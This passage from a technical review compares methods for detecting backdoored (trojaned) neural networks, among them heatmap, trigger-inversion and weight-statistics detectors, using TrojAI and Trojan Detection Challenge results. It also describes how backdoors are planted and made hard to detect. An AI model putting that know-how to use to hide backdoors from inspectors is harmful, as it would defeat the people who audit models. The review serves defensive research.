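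| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One clean model therefore gives almost no information about the false-alarm rate. NeuronInspect later raised no false alarms on 20 clean photograph classifiers, but the researchers had chosen the threshold using those same models, so even the 14% limit on the false-alarm rate doesn't hold for a new model.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six clean models its inventors tested, but a sample that small is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 39%. *SecurityNet* later found a rate of 21% on public CIFAR-10 models. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean traffic-sign classifiers built on MobileNet, a compact network design. Ten models is also a small sample, so the true rate for such classifiers could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless repeat the mistaken claim that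 a flagged model is more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

### Ordinary reasons for a suspicious heatmap

A clean network can depend on a small symbol. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a clean model from the second round of the TrojAI competition that classifies artificial traffic signs. Two of the signs are blue octagons that differ only in a small central symbol. The scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS both reported a trojan, because a patch resembling the first sign's symbol makes the model mistake the second sign for the first. A heatmap for the first sign's label might well highlight the symbol's position in every centred image. It would then be sparse, smooth and persistent, even though the network classifies the sign correctly.

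A network can also depend on a mark that has nothing to do with the task. In a well-known case, heatmaps of a classifier for horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one of the two classes. A hospital tag or an unchanging background can mislead a network in the same way. An accuracy test is unlikely to expose such a shortcut because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, the test images often contain the same misleading pattern as the training images.

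Unlike planted triggers, natural shortcuts like these are often present in the inspector's own images. A heatmap is much more likely to highlight a mark that is in the image than one that isn't. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to the training images, so it mistook sheep without the patch for cows. On one of these misclassified images, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep and did not reveal that the patch was missing.

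### Heatmaps that highlight unused marks

A controlled experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, measured this difference. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using three versions of the same photographs:

- In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue.
- In the second, half of each had it, so it was useless.
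- In the third, no image had it.

The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their AUC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on images where the watermark no longer indicated the class.

Clark and colleagues then computed the importance of pixels in the watermarked area relative to the average pixel in the image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the explanation method. Whether the watermark had been a useful or useless clue in training accounted for only 2% to 3%.

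A ratio of 1 means that the heatmaps of clean images did not reveal the shortcut, even in networks that relied on it. The ratio of 2 means false alarms are possible, since a network can highlight a watermark that it doesn't use. The networks that had never seen the watermark in training highlighted it most.

The experiment included deconvolution, which is one possible reading of NeuronInspect's clipping rule, but not guided backpropagation, which is the more likely reading. It also did not compare heatmaps for different labels, so its results do not directly give a false-alarm rate for NeuronInspect.

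The X-ray and dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues included guided backpropagation. In the table, "tag found" is the similarity between a faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The false-alarm measure is the similarity between a normal network's heatmaps of tagged images and a faulty network's. When this similarity is high, the normal network looks as if it relies on the tag.

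| Task | Tag found, plain gradient | Tag found, guided backpropagation | False-alarm measure, plain gradient | False-alarm measure, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Guided backpropagation was the best of the study's four heatmap methods at highlighting a known tag, but also the most prone to false alarms. Both results make sense if the method tends to reproduce whatever stands out in the image.

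In the trial with 200 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. Without any explanation, the median rating was 4 for both the normal and the faulty model. With heatmaps from SmoothGrad, a method that averages noisy gradients, the faulty model's median fell to 3, even when participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The faulty model's median was below 3 in only one group, whose participants had been warned and used a method that tests for concepts named in advance.

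### Natural triggers in the TrojAI competition

Some clean models have patterns that work like triggers. The TrojAI programme studied these patterns because they might explain why detectors wrongly flag clean models. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies that somebody intended harm.

They first looked for clean models that were hard to judge. A clean model became a candidate if at most half of the competing teams' best detectors classified it as clean. Over the first twelve rounds, which included language models as well as image classifiers, 126 of 1,730 clean test models (about 7%) qualified. The share was 4% to 14% in nine rounds and 3% or less in the other three.

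These numbers measure how often detectors agreed on a wrong answer, not how often natural triggers occur. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Yet only 2 of the 72 clean test models in that round became candidates. Perhaps the best detectors ignored most natural triggers by then, or different teams made mistakes on different models.

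Reese and colleagues compared the candidates with random groups of clean models to see what the candidates had in common. They tended to have stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, misleading changes to its input. In round 5, half of the candidates came from one of the eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and neither proves a cause. The link with adversarial training is surprising because, according to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced such training in round 3 partly to suppress natural triggers.

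### How natural triggers compare with planted ones

Reese and colleagues tested directly for natural triggers by searching for patches that would fool the round 11 traffic-sign models. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of a sign, much like the planted triggers.

On trojaned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the attacker's trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a sign the attacker had chosen to disguise, 73% produced the attacker's target label. With these rediscovered triggers excluded, clean and trojaned models were about equally easy to fool. None of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black or random-noise patches were much less effective than optimised ones, so covering part of the sign was usually not enough to fool a model.

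Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the competition's scores. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. They wanted to know whether detectors wrongly flag the clean models that are easiest to fool, but only one of the 108 clean models in round 11 was a candidate.

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) consider natural triggers as dangerous as planted ones. They found 315 natural triggers in 56 clean models from the internet, with at least one in every model. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best natural patches worked 76% to 96% of the time. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made a clean VGG-16 network give the same label to 94% of the ImageNet validation images. The planted trigger they compared it with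 covered 4.6% of the image.

The total of 315 includes some easy cases. One type of trigger replaces half of the image with part of a picture from another class, and it worked almost every time, which Tao and colleagues call unsurprising. By contrast, slightly warping the image works well as a planted trigger but had an average success rate of only 32% on the clean CIFAR-10 models.

The results for small patches are harder to dismiss, and they seem to conflict with TrojAI's limit of 80%. The tests may explain the difference. The TrojAI patches had to keep working under simulated rain, fog and other changes, and the organisers had trained the models to resist attack. Tao and colleagues used ordinary downloaded models and reported the most successful trigger of each type. Inspectors are likely to examine ordinary models too, so Tao and colleagues' higher figures are probably the better guide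 to practice.

The training data seems to be an important reason that clean classifiers look trojaned. Tao and colleagues built triggers using three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on five others with different designs, and most still worked more than 70% of the time. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) also found that small patterns learned from clean data can act as triggers. If many networks learn the same weakness from a popular dataset, comparing a suspicious model with another trained on that data may not reveal anything unusual.

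Other natural weaknesses are not confined to one part of the image. Reese and colleagues trained a network to identify buildings and other sites in satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was very different for images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but this difference was too large to result from the search alone. Morning light affects the whole picture, so a test for small, compact highlights would probably miss this weakness.

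### Filtering out false alarms with attribution

Explanation methods can also help after a scanner has flagged a classifier. Liu and colleagues tested this on ABS, which reconstructs a trigger that changes one label into another. They assumed that a natural trigger resembles the target label's ordinary features, while a planted trigger adds something foreign to them.

One filter uses integrated gradients to find the 10% of neurons in an inner layer that matter most for images of the target label, and does the same for images with the reconstructed trigger. It then compares the activity of the neurons that appear in both groups. If the activity is similar, the filter treats the trigger as natural and cancels the alarm.

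The table shows the results for patch triggers in TrojAI's second round. A detector that labeled every model clean would be 67% accurate.

| Method | Trojaned models caught, of 276 | Clean models flagged, of 552 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS alone | 254 | 218 | 71% |
| ABS, comparing all neurons | 188 | 93 | 78% |
| ABS with integrated gradients | 172 | 29 | 84% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 | 19 | 88% |

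Integrated gradients removed 87% of the false alarms but also lost 32% of the correct detections. Comparing all neurons instead of only the important ones left three times as many false alarms. However, Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of trigger on these same models, so the filter would probably do worse on new models.

The filter's benefit also depends on how common trojans are. If one model in 100 were trojaned, about 2% of the models that ABS flagged would be trojaned. The filter would raise this to about 11%, so most flagged models would still be clean.

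EX-RAY, Liu and colleagues' own filter, did better by looking for the features that separate two labels. It finds the smallest set of neurons such that swapping their activity between images of the two labels also swaps the network's predictions. It finds a second set in the same way for images with and without the trigger. If the sets largely overlap, the trigger uses the same features that distinguish the labels, so EX-RAY classifies it as natural. This can go wrong when a planted trigger resembles a real feature. In one trojaned model, the trigger was a red polygon and the two signs differed in whether their border was red or white, so EX-RAY discarded a correct detection.

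These filters all measure the importance of neurons inside the network rather than using a pixel heatmap, and they need a reconstructed trigger. Liu and colleagues avoided comparing pixels because the same feature can appear in different parts of different images. Their results therefore do not show that a heatmap's sparseness or persistence can separate planted triggers from natural ones. NeuronInspect also produces no trigger for these filters to examine.

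### A false alarm or a useful warning

Liu and colleagues count an alarm about a natural trigger as an error. They argue that two similar birds will always share features that can confuse a classifier, and that the model's maker should not be blamed for that. The owner may also need to respond differently to the two kinds of model, because one with a planted backdoor is malicious and should not be used, while one with a natural weakness may be acceptable with precautions.

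Clean and trojaned models may also respond differently to repair. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five trojaned CIFAR-10 models to ignore their reconstructed triggers, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work. The average size rose from 19 to 97 in the trojaned models but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. With so few models, this is only preliminary evidence that natural triggers are harder to remove.

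The six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also worked on the study by Tao and colleagues, who say that attackers can exploit natural and planted triggers equally. The two positions are compatible, because somebody deciding whether to trust a supplier needs to know if the trigger was planted, while somebody deciding whether to put a classifier in a car needs to know if a sticker can fool it. Reese and colleagues report that some trojan detectors can also help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

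Some researchers now use heatmaps to look for natural shortcuts, such as hospital tags or watermarks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues, 2025) proposes an automated audit that uses attribution maps to locate regions a model may be using as shortcuts. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups such maps to find spatial patterns that recur across images, which is close to what NeuronInspect calls persistence.

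An alarm is useful in this way only if it identifies a real weakness, and NeuronInspect's alarm doesn't establish that. The heatmap might highlight something the network doesn't use, or the label's map might just be faint. Neural Cleanse at least produces a patch that the inspector can examine and try on other images. *SecurityNet* dismissed Neural Cleanse's alarms based on the reconstructed triggers, one of which was the outline of a whole digit 8.

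An inspector could get similar evidence by running trigger inversion only on the label that NeuronInspect flags. At the speeds Huang and colleagues measured, this would take about 13 seconds for one traffic-sign label, compared with more than nine minutes for all 43. If no small patch makes the network classify other signs as that label, the alarm is probably false, at least for patch triggers. If one does, the weakness is real, and the inspector can check whether the patch resembles part of the sign or something foreign to it.

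## Detectors trained on heatmap features

Huang and colleagues decided in advance that a target label's heatmap should be sparse, smooth and persistent. An inspector with many models known to be clean or trojaned could instead compute their heatmaps and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. The survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) calls such detectors meta classifiers.

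A trained detector can pick up differences between trojaned and clean networks that nobody predicted. However, it learns whatever separates the two groups, which may have little to do with trojans. If all the trojaned networks were trained for longer than the clean ones, the detector might just learn to recognise long training.

### How TrojanInterpret works

In *TrojanInterpret*, Pilipenko, Nutfullin and colleagues trained a trojan detector on saliency maps. They used networks from a 2022 competition, which Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. For the competition's detection task, the organisers trained 3,000 networks on MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs, CIFAR-10 photographs and CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 labels. Half were trojaned, with equal numbers of patch and blended triggers.

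The organisers designed these trojans to be hard to detect. They retrained clean networks on poisoned data while penalising differences from the clean ones, and they trained each network to behave normally on inputs containing a wrong trigger.

For each of the four datasets, TrojanInterpret goes through six steps:

1. Pick one trojaned network and a random set of clean images.
2. Make two altered copies of each image, one that excites the network's output for the image's label as strongly as possible and one that suppresses it.
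3. Stamp randomly generated patch and blended triggers on the originals and the copies.
4. Give these images to every labelled network and compute plain-gradient saliency maps.
5. Keep the brightest values in each map, for example the top 10% or 3%, and make histograms that count how many fall into each range.
6. Train a classifier on the histograms, using the known answers.

To excite a label c in step 2, the program searches for the image x that maximises

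log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives the label, and the second term discourages large pixel values. Pilipenko and colleagues added this step because clean and trojaned networks produced only slightly different results on ordinary images, even when the images had random triggers stamped on them. NeuronInspect has to work with ordinary images that have no trigger.

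The detector also did better when the saliency maps were not individually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the size of a map's values, as well as its shape, seems to carry information about trojans.

The description of the experiment differs somewhat from these steps. It has 100 suppressed images, each in three versions (plain, with a patch and with a blended trigger), and three numbers for each version (the maximum, the 99th percentile and the 97th percentile), for a total of 900 numbers per network.

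| Dataset | Blended triggers, AUC | Blended triggers, accuracy | Patch triggers, AUC | Patch triggers, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 95% | 0.60 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 98% | 0.55 | 66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 98% | 0.68 | 65% |
| GTSRB | 0.88 | 96% | 0.53 | 57% |
| Reported average | 0.84 | 96% | 0.57 | 62% |

The reported average AUC for patches is 0.57, although the four values listed above it average 0.59. Either way, the detector was not much better than guessing.

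The accuracies for blended triggers look too high to fit the AUCs. A detector that classifies 98% of the CIFAR-10 networks correctly must have an AUC well above 0.80, unless either clean or trojaned networks made up at most about a tenth of the test set. The competition's networks were split far more evenly, so it is safer to rely on the lower AUCs.

If patch and blended triggers are equally common, the two averages give an overall AUC of about 0.7. Neural Cleanse scored 0.74 on the competition's test networks, so TrojanInterpret did not clearly outperform it on these hard cases.

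### Why patches were harder to detect

NeuronInspect's reasoning implies that patches should be easier to detect than blended triggers, because a patch in a fixed place should leave a sparse, smooth and persistent mark while a blended trigger leaves a diffuse one. Pilipenko and colleagues suggest that patches were instead harder to detect because they cover a small area and so have little effect on whole-image statistics.

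That can only be part of the explanation. A 3-by-3 patch covers less than 1% of a 32-by-32 image, so it would hardly change a histogram of all the pixels. But if the patch had the strongest gradients, its nine pixels would make up nearly all of the brightest 1% of the map, which is about ten pixels, and the 99th percentile should reveal it. The patch's gradients were probably not unusually strong, either because the backdoor was dormant or because ordinary features had equally strong gradients.

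The histograms also discard pixel positions, so they cannot distinguish a compact spot from scattered dots, or a spot that stays in place from one that moves. TrojanInterpret therefore tests something close to sparseness, and its failure on patches is little evidence about smoothness or persistence.

The random triggers may also have made the blended attacks easier to detect. The competition's blended triggers were random noise over the whole image, and TrojanInterpret stamps similar noise on its test images. A network that has learned to respond to one noise pattern and ignore others was probably trained on many noisy images, whereas a clean network was not. The detector may have picked up this difference. A random patch is less likely to help, since it would usually have the wrong pattern and position.

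### Attributions for neurons instead of pixels

An earlier detector did better on patches. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, looked for the neurons in a network's second-to-last layer that encode the trigger. Like NeuronInspect, their method uses clean images and examines labels that the network did not choose:

1. For each label, calculate how much every neuron contributes to that label's score on clean images that the network assigns to other labels.
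2. Force the highest-ranked neurons to twice the layer's maximum activity, a few at a time, and record how the network's accuracy falls.
3. Give the accuracy curves for all labels to a trained classifier, which ignores the order of the labels and can handle any number of them.

If a few neurons activate the backdoor, accuracy drops sharply as soon as the program excites them, whereas in a clean network it falls more gradually.

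In one trojaned network, the neurons that mattered most on triggered images also had high attributions for the target label on clean images. Sikka and colleagues explain that these neurons respond to ordinary features as well as to the trigger. This supports the idea that clean images can reveal a backdoor, though in the neurons rather than the pixels. Their second step also has an advantage over a heatmap, because it switches on neurons that clean images activate only weakly.

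The detector had an AUC of 0.95 on MNIST networks and 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72 on the first three TrojAI rounds, which used artificial traffic signs. The later rounds were harder because they had more network designs and more kinds of trigger. Several properties of the attack made a large difference in the second round:

| Attack | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon patch | 0.83 |
| Colour filter over the whole image | 0.65 |
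| Trigger works on one original label | 0.55 |
| Trigger works on two original labels | 0.63 |
| Trigger works on every original label | 0.95 |
| Less than 29% of training data poisoned | 0.62 |
| At least 29% poisoned | 0.78 |

Patch triggers were easier to detect than whole-image triggers here, the reverse of TrojanInterpret's result. Sikka and colleagues attribute this to the neurons behind a trigger being easier to identify when the trigger sits in one part of the image than when it covers the whole image. The two experiments used different networks and different whole-image triggers, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that how a detector summarises attributions matters at least as much as the shape of the trigger.

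The result for a single original label suggests that NeuronInspect could also miss such attacks. If a trigger turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs, the network need not respond to it on other images. Only the stop signs among the inspector's images might then show a trace of the trigger, and a score that combines all the images could hide it. Huang and colleagues did not test such an attack.

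### Malware detectors and game-playing agents

The best results for trained attribution detectors come from outside image classification. Reese and colleagues describe a Boston University method that computes attributions either by multiplying each input value by the gradient of the network's loss or by using integrated gradients. The method trains a classifier on features of these attributions from clean and trojaned models, then tests it on unseen models. Its AUC was as high as 0.99 on networks that detect malware in PDF files.

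Malware detectors may suit this approach unusually well. They often receive a fixed list of measurements of a file, so each input means the same thing for every file, whereas a pixel's meaning depends on what the photograph shows. The PDF networks were also small, with only a few layers.

The description does not specify which features the classifier used, but it lists two limits of the method. The results depend heavily on the baseline, especially for integrated gradients, so a baseline of zeros can give different attributions from an average input. The method may also fail on tasks such as object detection, where triggers usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions.

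SRI International, a research institute, used similar features to check agents for trojans. The agents were trained to play a simple game in which they move through a small world and have to avoid lava. At each step, an agent's network outputs a logit for every action and an estimate of how good its situation is. In situations without the trigger, the detector computes the Jacobian, a table of the gradients of all these outputs with respect to every input. A trained classifier then receives the Jacobians from many situations, along with a measure of how evenly the agent's probabilities are spread over its actions.

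In one illustrated case, a clean agent had negative attributions against entering the lava, while the trojaned agent had none. NeuronInspect would discard this evidence because it clips negative gradients.

The Jacobian detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the first version of the game and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a second version with randomised worlds. This is good evidence that gradients on clean inputs can reveal a trojan, at least in small agents for which the inspector has labelled examples. The two games were closely related, so the result does not show that the detector would work on an unfamiliar task.

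### Comparison with trigger inversion and weight analysis

Trigger inversion did better than attributions on the early image rounds. The other main approach, weight analysis, examines the network's parameters without running it on any input. A typical version calculates the mean, spread and extreme values of each layer's weights and trains a classifier on these numbers.

The table compares the AUCs. The attribution results for 2020 come from Sikka and colleagues, who tested on their own selection of the public models. The others come from Reese and colleagues. For trigger inversion and weight analysis, the table gives the best result reported. A dash means there is no figure to compare.

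| TrojAI round | Attributions | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, June 2020 | 0.89 | 0.91 | – |
| Traffic signs, August 2020 | 0.75 | 0.91 | – |
| Traffic signs, December 2020 | 0.72 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | – | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Lava game, July 2023 | 0.99 | – | 1.00 |
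| Randomised lava game, August 2023 | 0.98 | – | 0.95 |

Attributions did well on malware and games, but so did simple weight statistics, which may be partly because trojans in small networks are easy to find. Trigger inversion has its clearest advantage in object detection, where weight analysis struggled. However, it doesn't work equally well for every team. In the August 2020 round, three teams using it had AUCs of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.71.

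The most damaging comparison for TrojanInterpret is with the winning team in the competition that supplied its networks. That team had an AUC of 0.9998 in the detection task. Mazeika and colleagues explain that the team trained simple models on summary statistics of each layer's weights, which worked well on the MNIST and CIFAR networks. The method worked even though the attackers had made the trojaned networks resemble clean ones.

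Part of that success may come from recognising retraining, because the organisers made the trojaned networks by training clean ones a second time. Any detector that learns from the same collection could do this, including TrojanInterpret, which still did much worse.

Reese and colleagues' results with another weight-based detector for these networks show how much data preparation matters. Rearranging the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change what a network does, so the 500th weight in one network may have nothing to do with the 500th in another. The detector therefore sorts each layer's weights by size before giving them to a linear classifier. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on MNIST, from 0.71 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 on the traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 1.0 with or without sorting.

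### Fast detectors from 2026

Two detectors from 2026 examine only the end of the network, where it turns features into a score for each label. The one in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* computes up to 62 indicators for each label from the last layer's parameters, such as the label's average weight and how much its weights differ from those of other labels. It then averages each label's indicators into one number and compares the pattern of these numbers with the average pattern in clean models.

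On 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models, this detector caught 97.2% of the trojans and raised false alarms on 1.0% of the clean models. Neural Cleanse caught 45.3% and raised false alarms on 13.8%. This detector took about a millisecond per model, thousands of times faster than NeuronInspect. On a larger set with 382 clean models, this detector's false-alarm rate rose to 4.2%.

An older detector in the same test, which uses only the average weight of each label, caught 64.1% of the trojans. Using all 62 indicators raised this to 95.9%, and choosing the best ones for each dataset and network design raised it only slightly further, to 97.2%. Even the version with all 62 needed labelled models to set its threshold.

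These measurements also suggest that NeuronInspect could miss some trojans. In several of the trojaned models, training had noticeably increased the target label's last-layer weights. Larger weights tend to raise that label's heatmap scores, and NeuronInspect flags only low scores.

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second detector, which feeds random numbers into the final part of the network, called the head, in place of image features. A backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that the network assigns to the target label, so the head gives that label, or a very high score for it, to an unusually large share of the random inputs. A clean network's responses are more evenly spread.

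This method needs no images or gradients. On more than 6,000 trojaned and 700 clean models, it detected 99.0% of the trojans with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, taking 12.7 milliseconds per model. It may work where clean-image heatmaps are weak because random features can reach parts of the head that ordinary images leave inactive.

Other recent work still uses clean images but tries to remove the influence of ordinary features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that a clean label with very strong features can look as suspicious as a target label. Both ordinary features and the trigger contribute to a target label's score, so the method suppresses the ordinary features while it searches for a backdoor. It needs a few clean images per label. Heatmap detectors face the same difficulty with strong ordinary features, and a similar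 correction might help them, but NeuronInspect has none.

### The need for labelled models

TrojanInterpret had 1,000 labelled networks for training, and Sikka and colleagues trained on 80% of the roughly 1,000 models in each TrojAI round. Even *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, whose detector runs in milliseconds, used 160 clean and 864 trojaned models to choose indicators and thresholds. NeuronInspect needs no labelled networks once someone has chosen its weights.

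The number of training models a detector needs depends on how similar they are to the model under inspection. One of SRI's detectors for the TrojAI images, which trains a classifier on reconstructed triggers, became about 10% more accurate with every tenfold increase in training models. By contrast, the detector that sorts weights had an AUC above 0.95 after training on just 20 networks that classify pictures of clothing. Its AUC reached 0.99 even when the training and test networks had different triggers, a checkerboard in one set and a watermark in the other. An inspector who knows the data and network design could train 20 such small networks with fairly little computation, but training 20 large models would require a lot.

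Small changes in how the models were made can also undermine a trained detector. Sorting the weights helped with the competition's networks, which started from random values. But in a TrojAI round where the networks started from a published model, the weights were already aligned across networks, and sorting lowered the AUC for one design from 1.0 to 0.80.

Reese and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by running detectors from each of three rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors did well only on the round they were built for, even though all three rounds used image classifiers. SRI's entries for the February 2021 round, for example, did well there but poorly on the two earlier rounds. Another team's entries transferred better with each round, so experience with more varied models seems to help.

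Transfer between different kinds of AI was weaker still. Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods to each new domain. The 0.99 for PDF malware therefore doesn't show how well an attribution detector would work on photographs, and a buyer would need new labelled models to find out.
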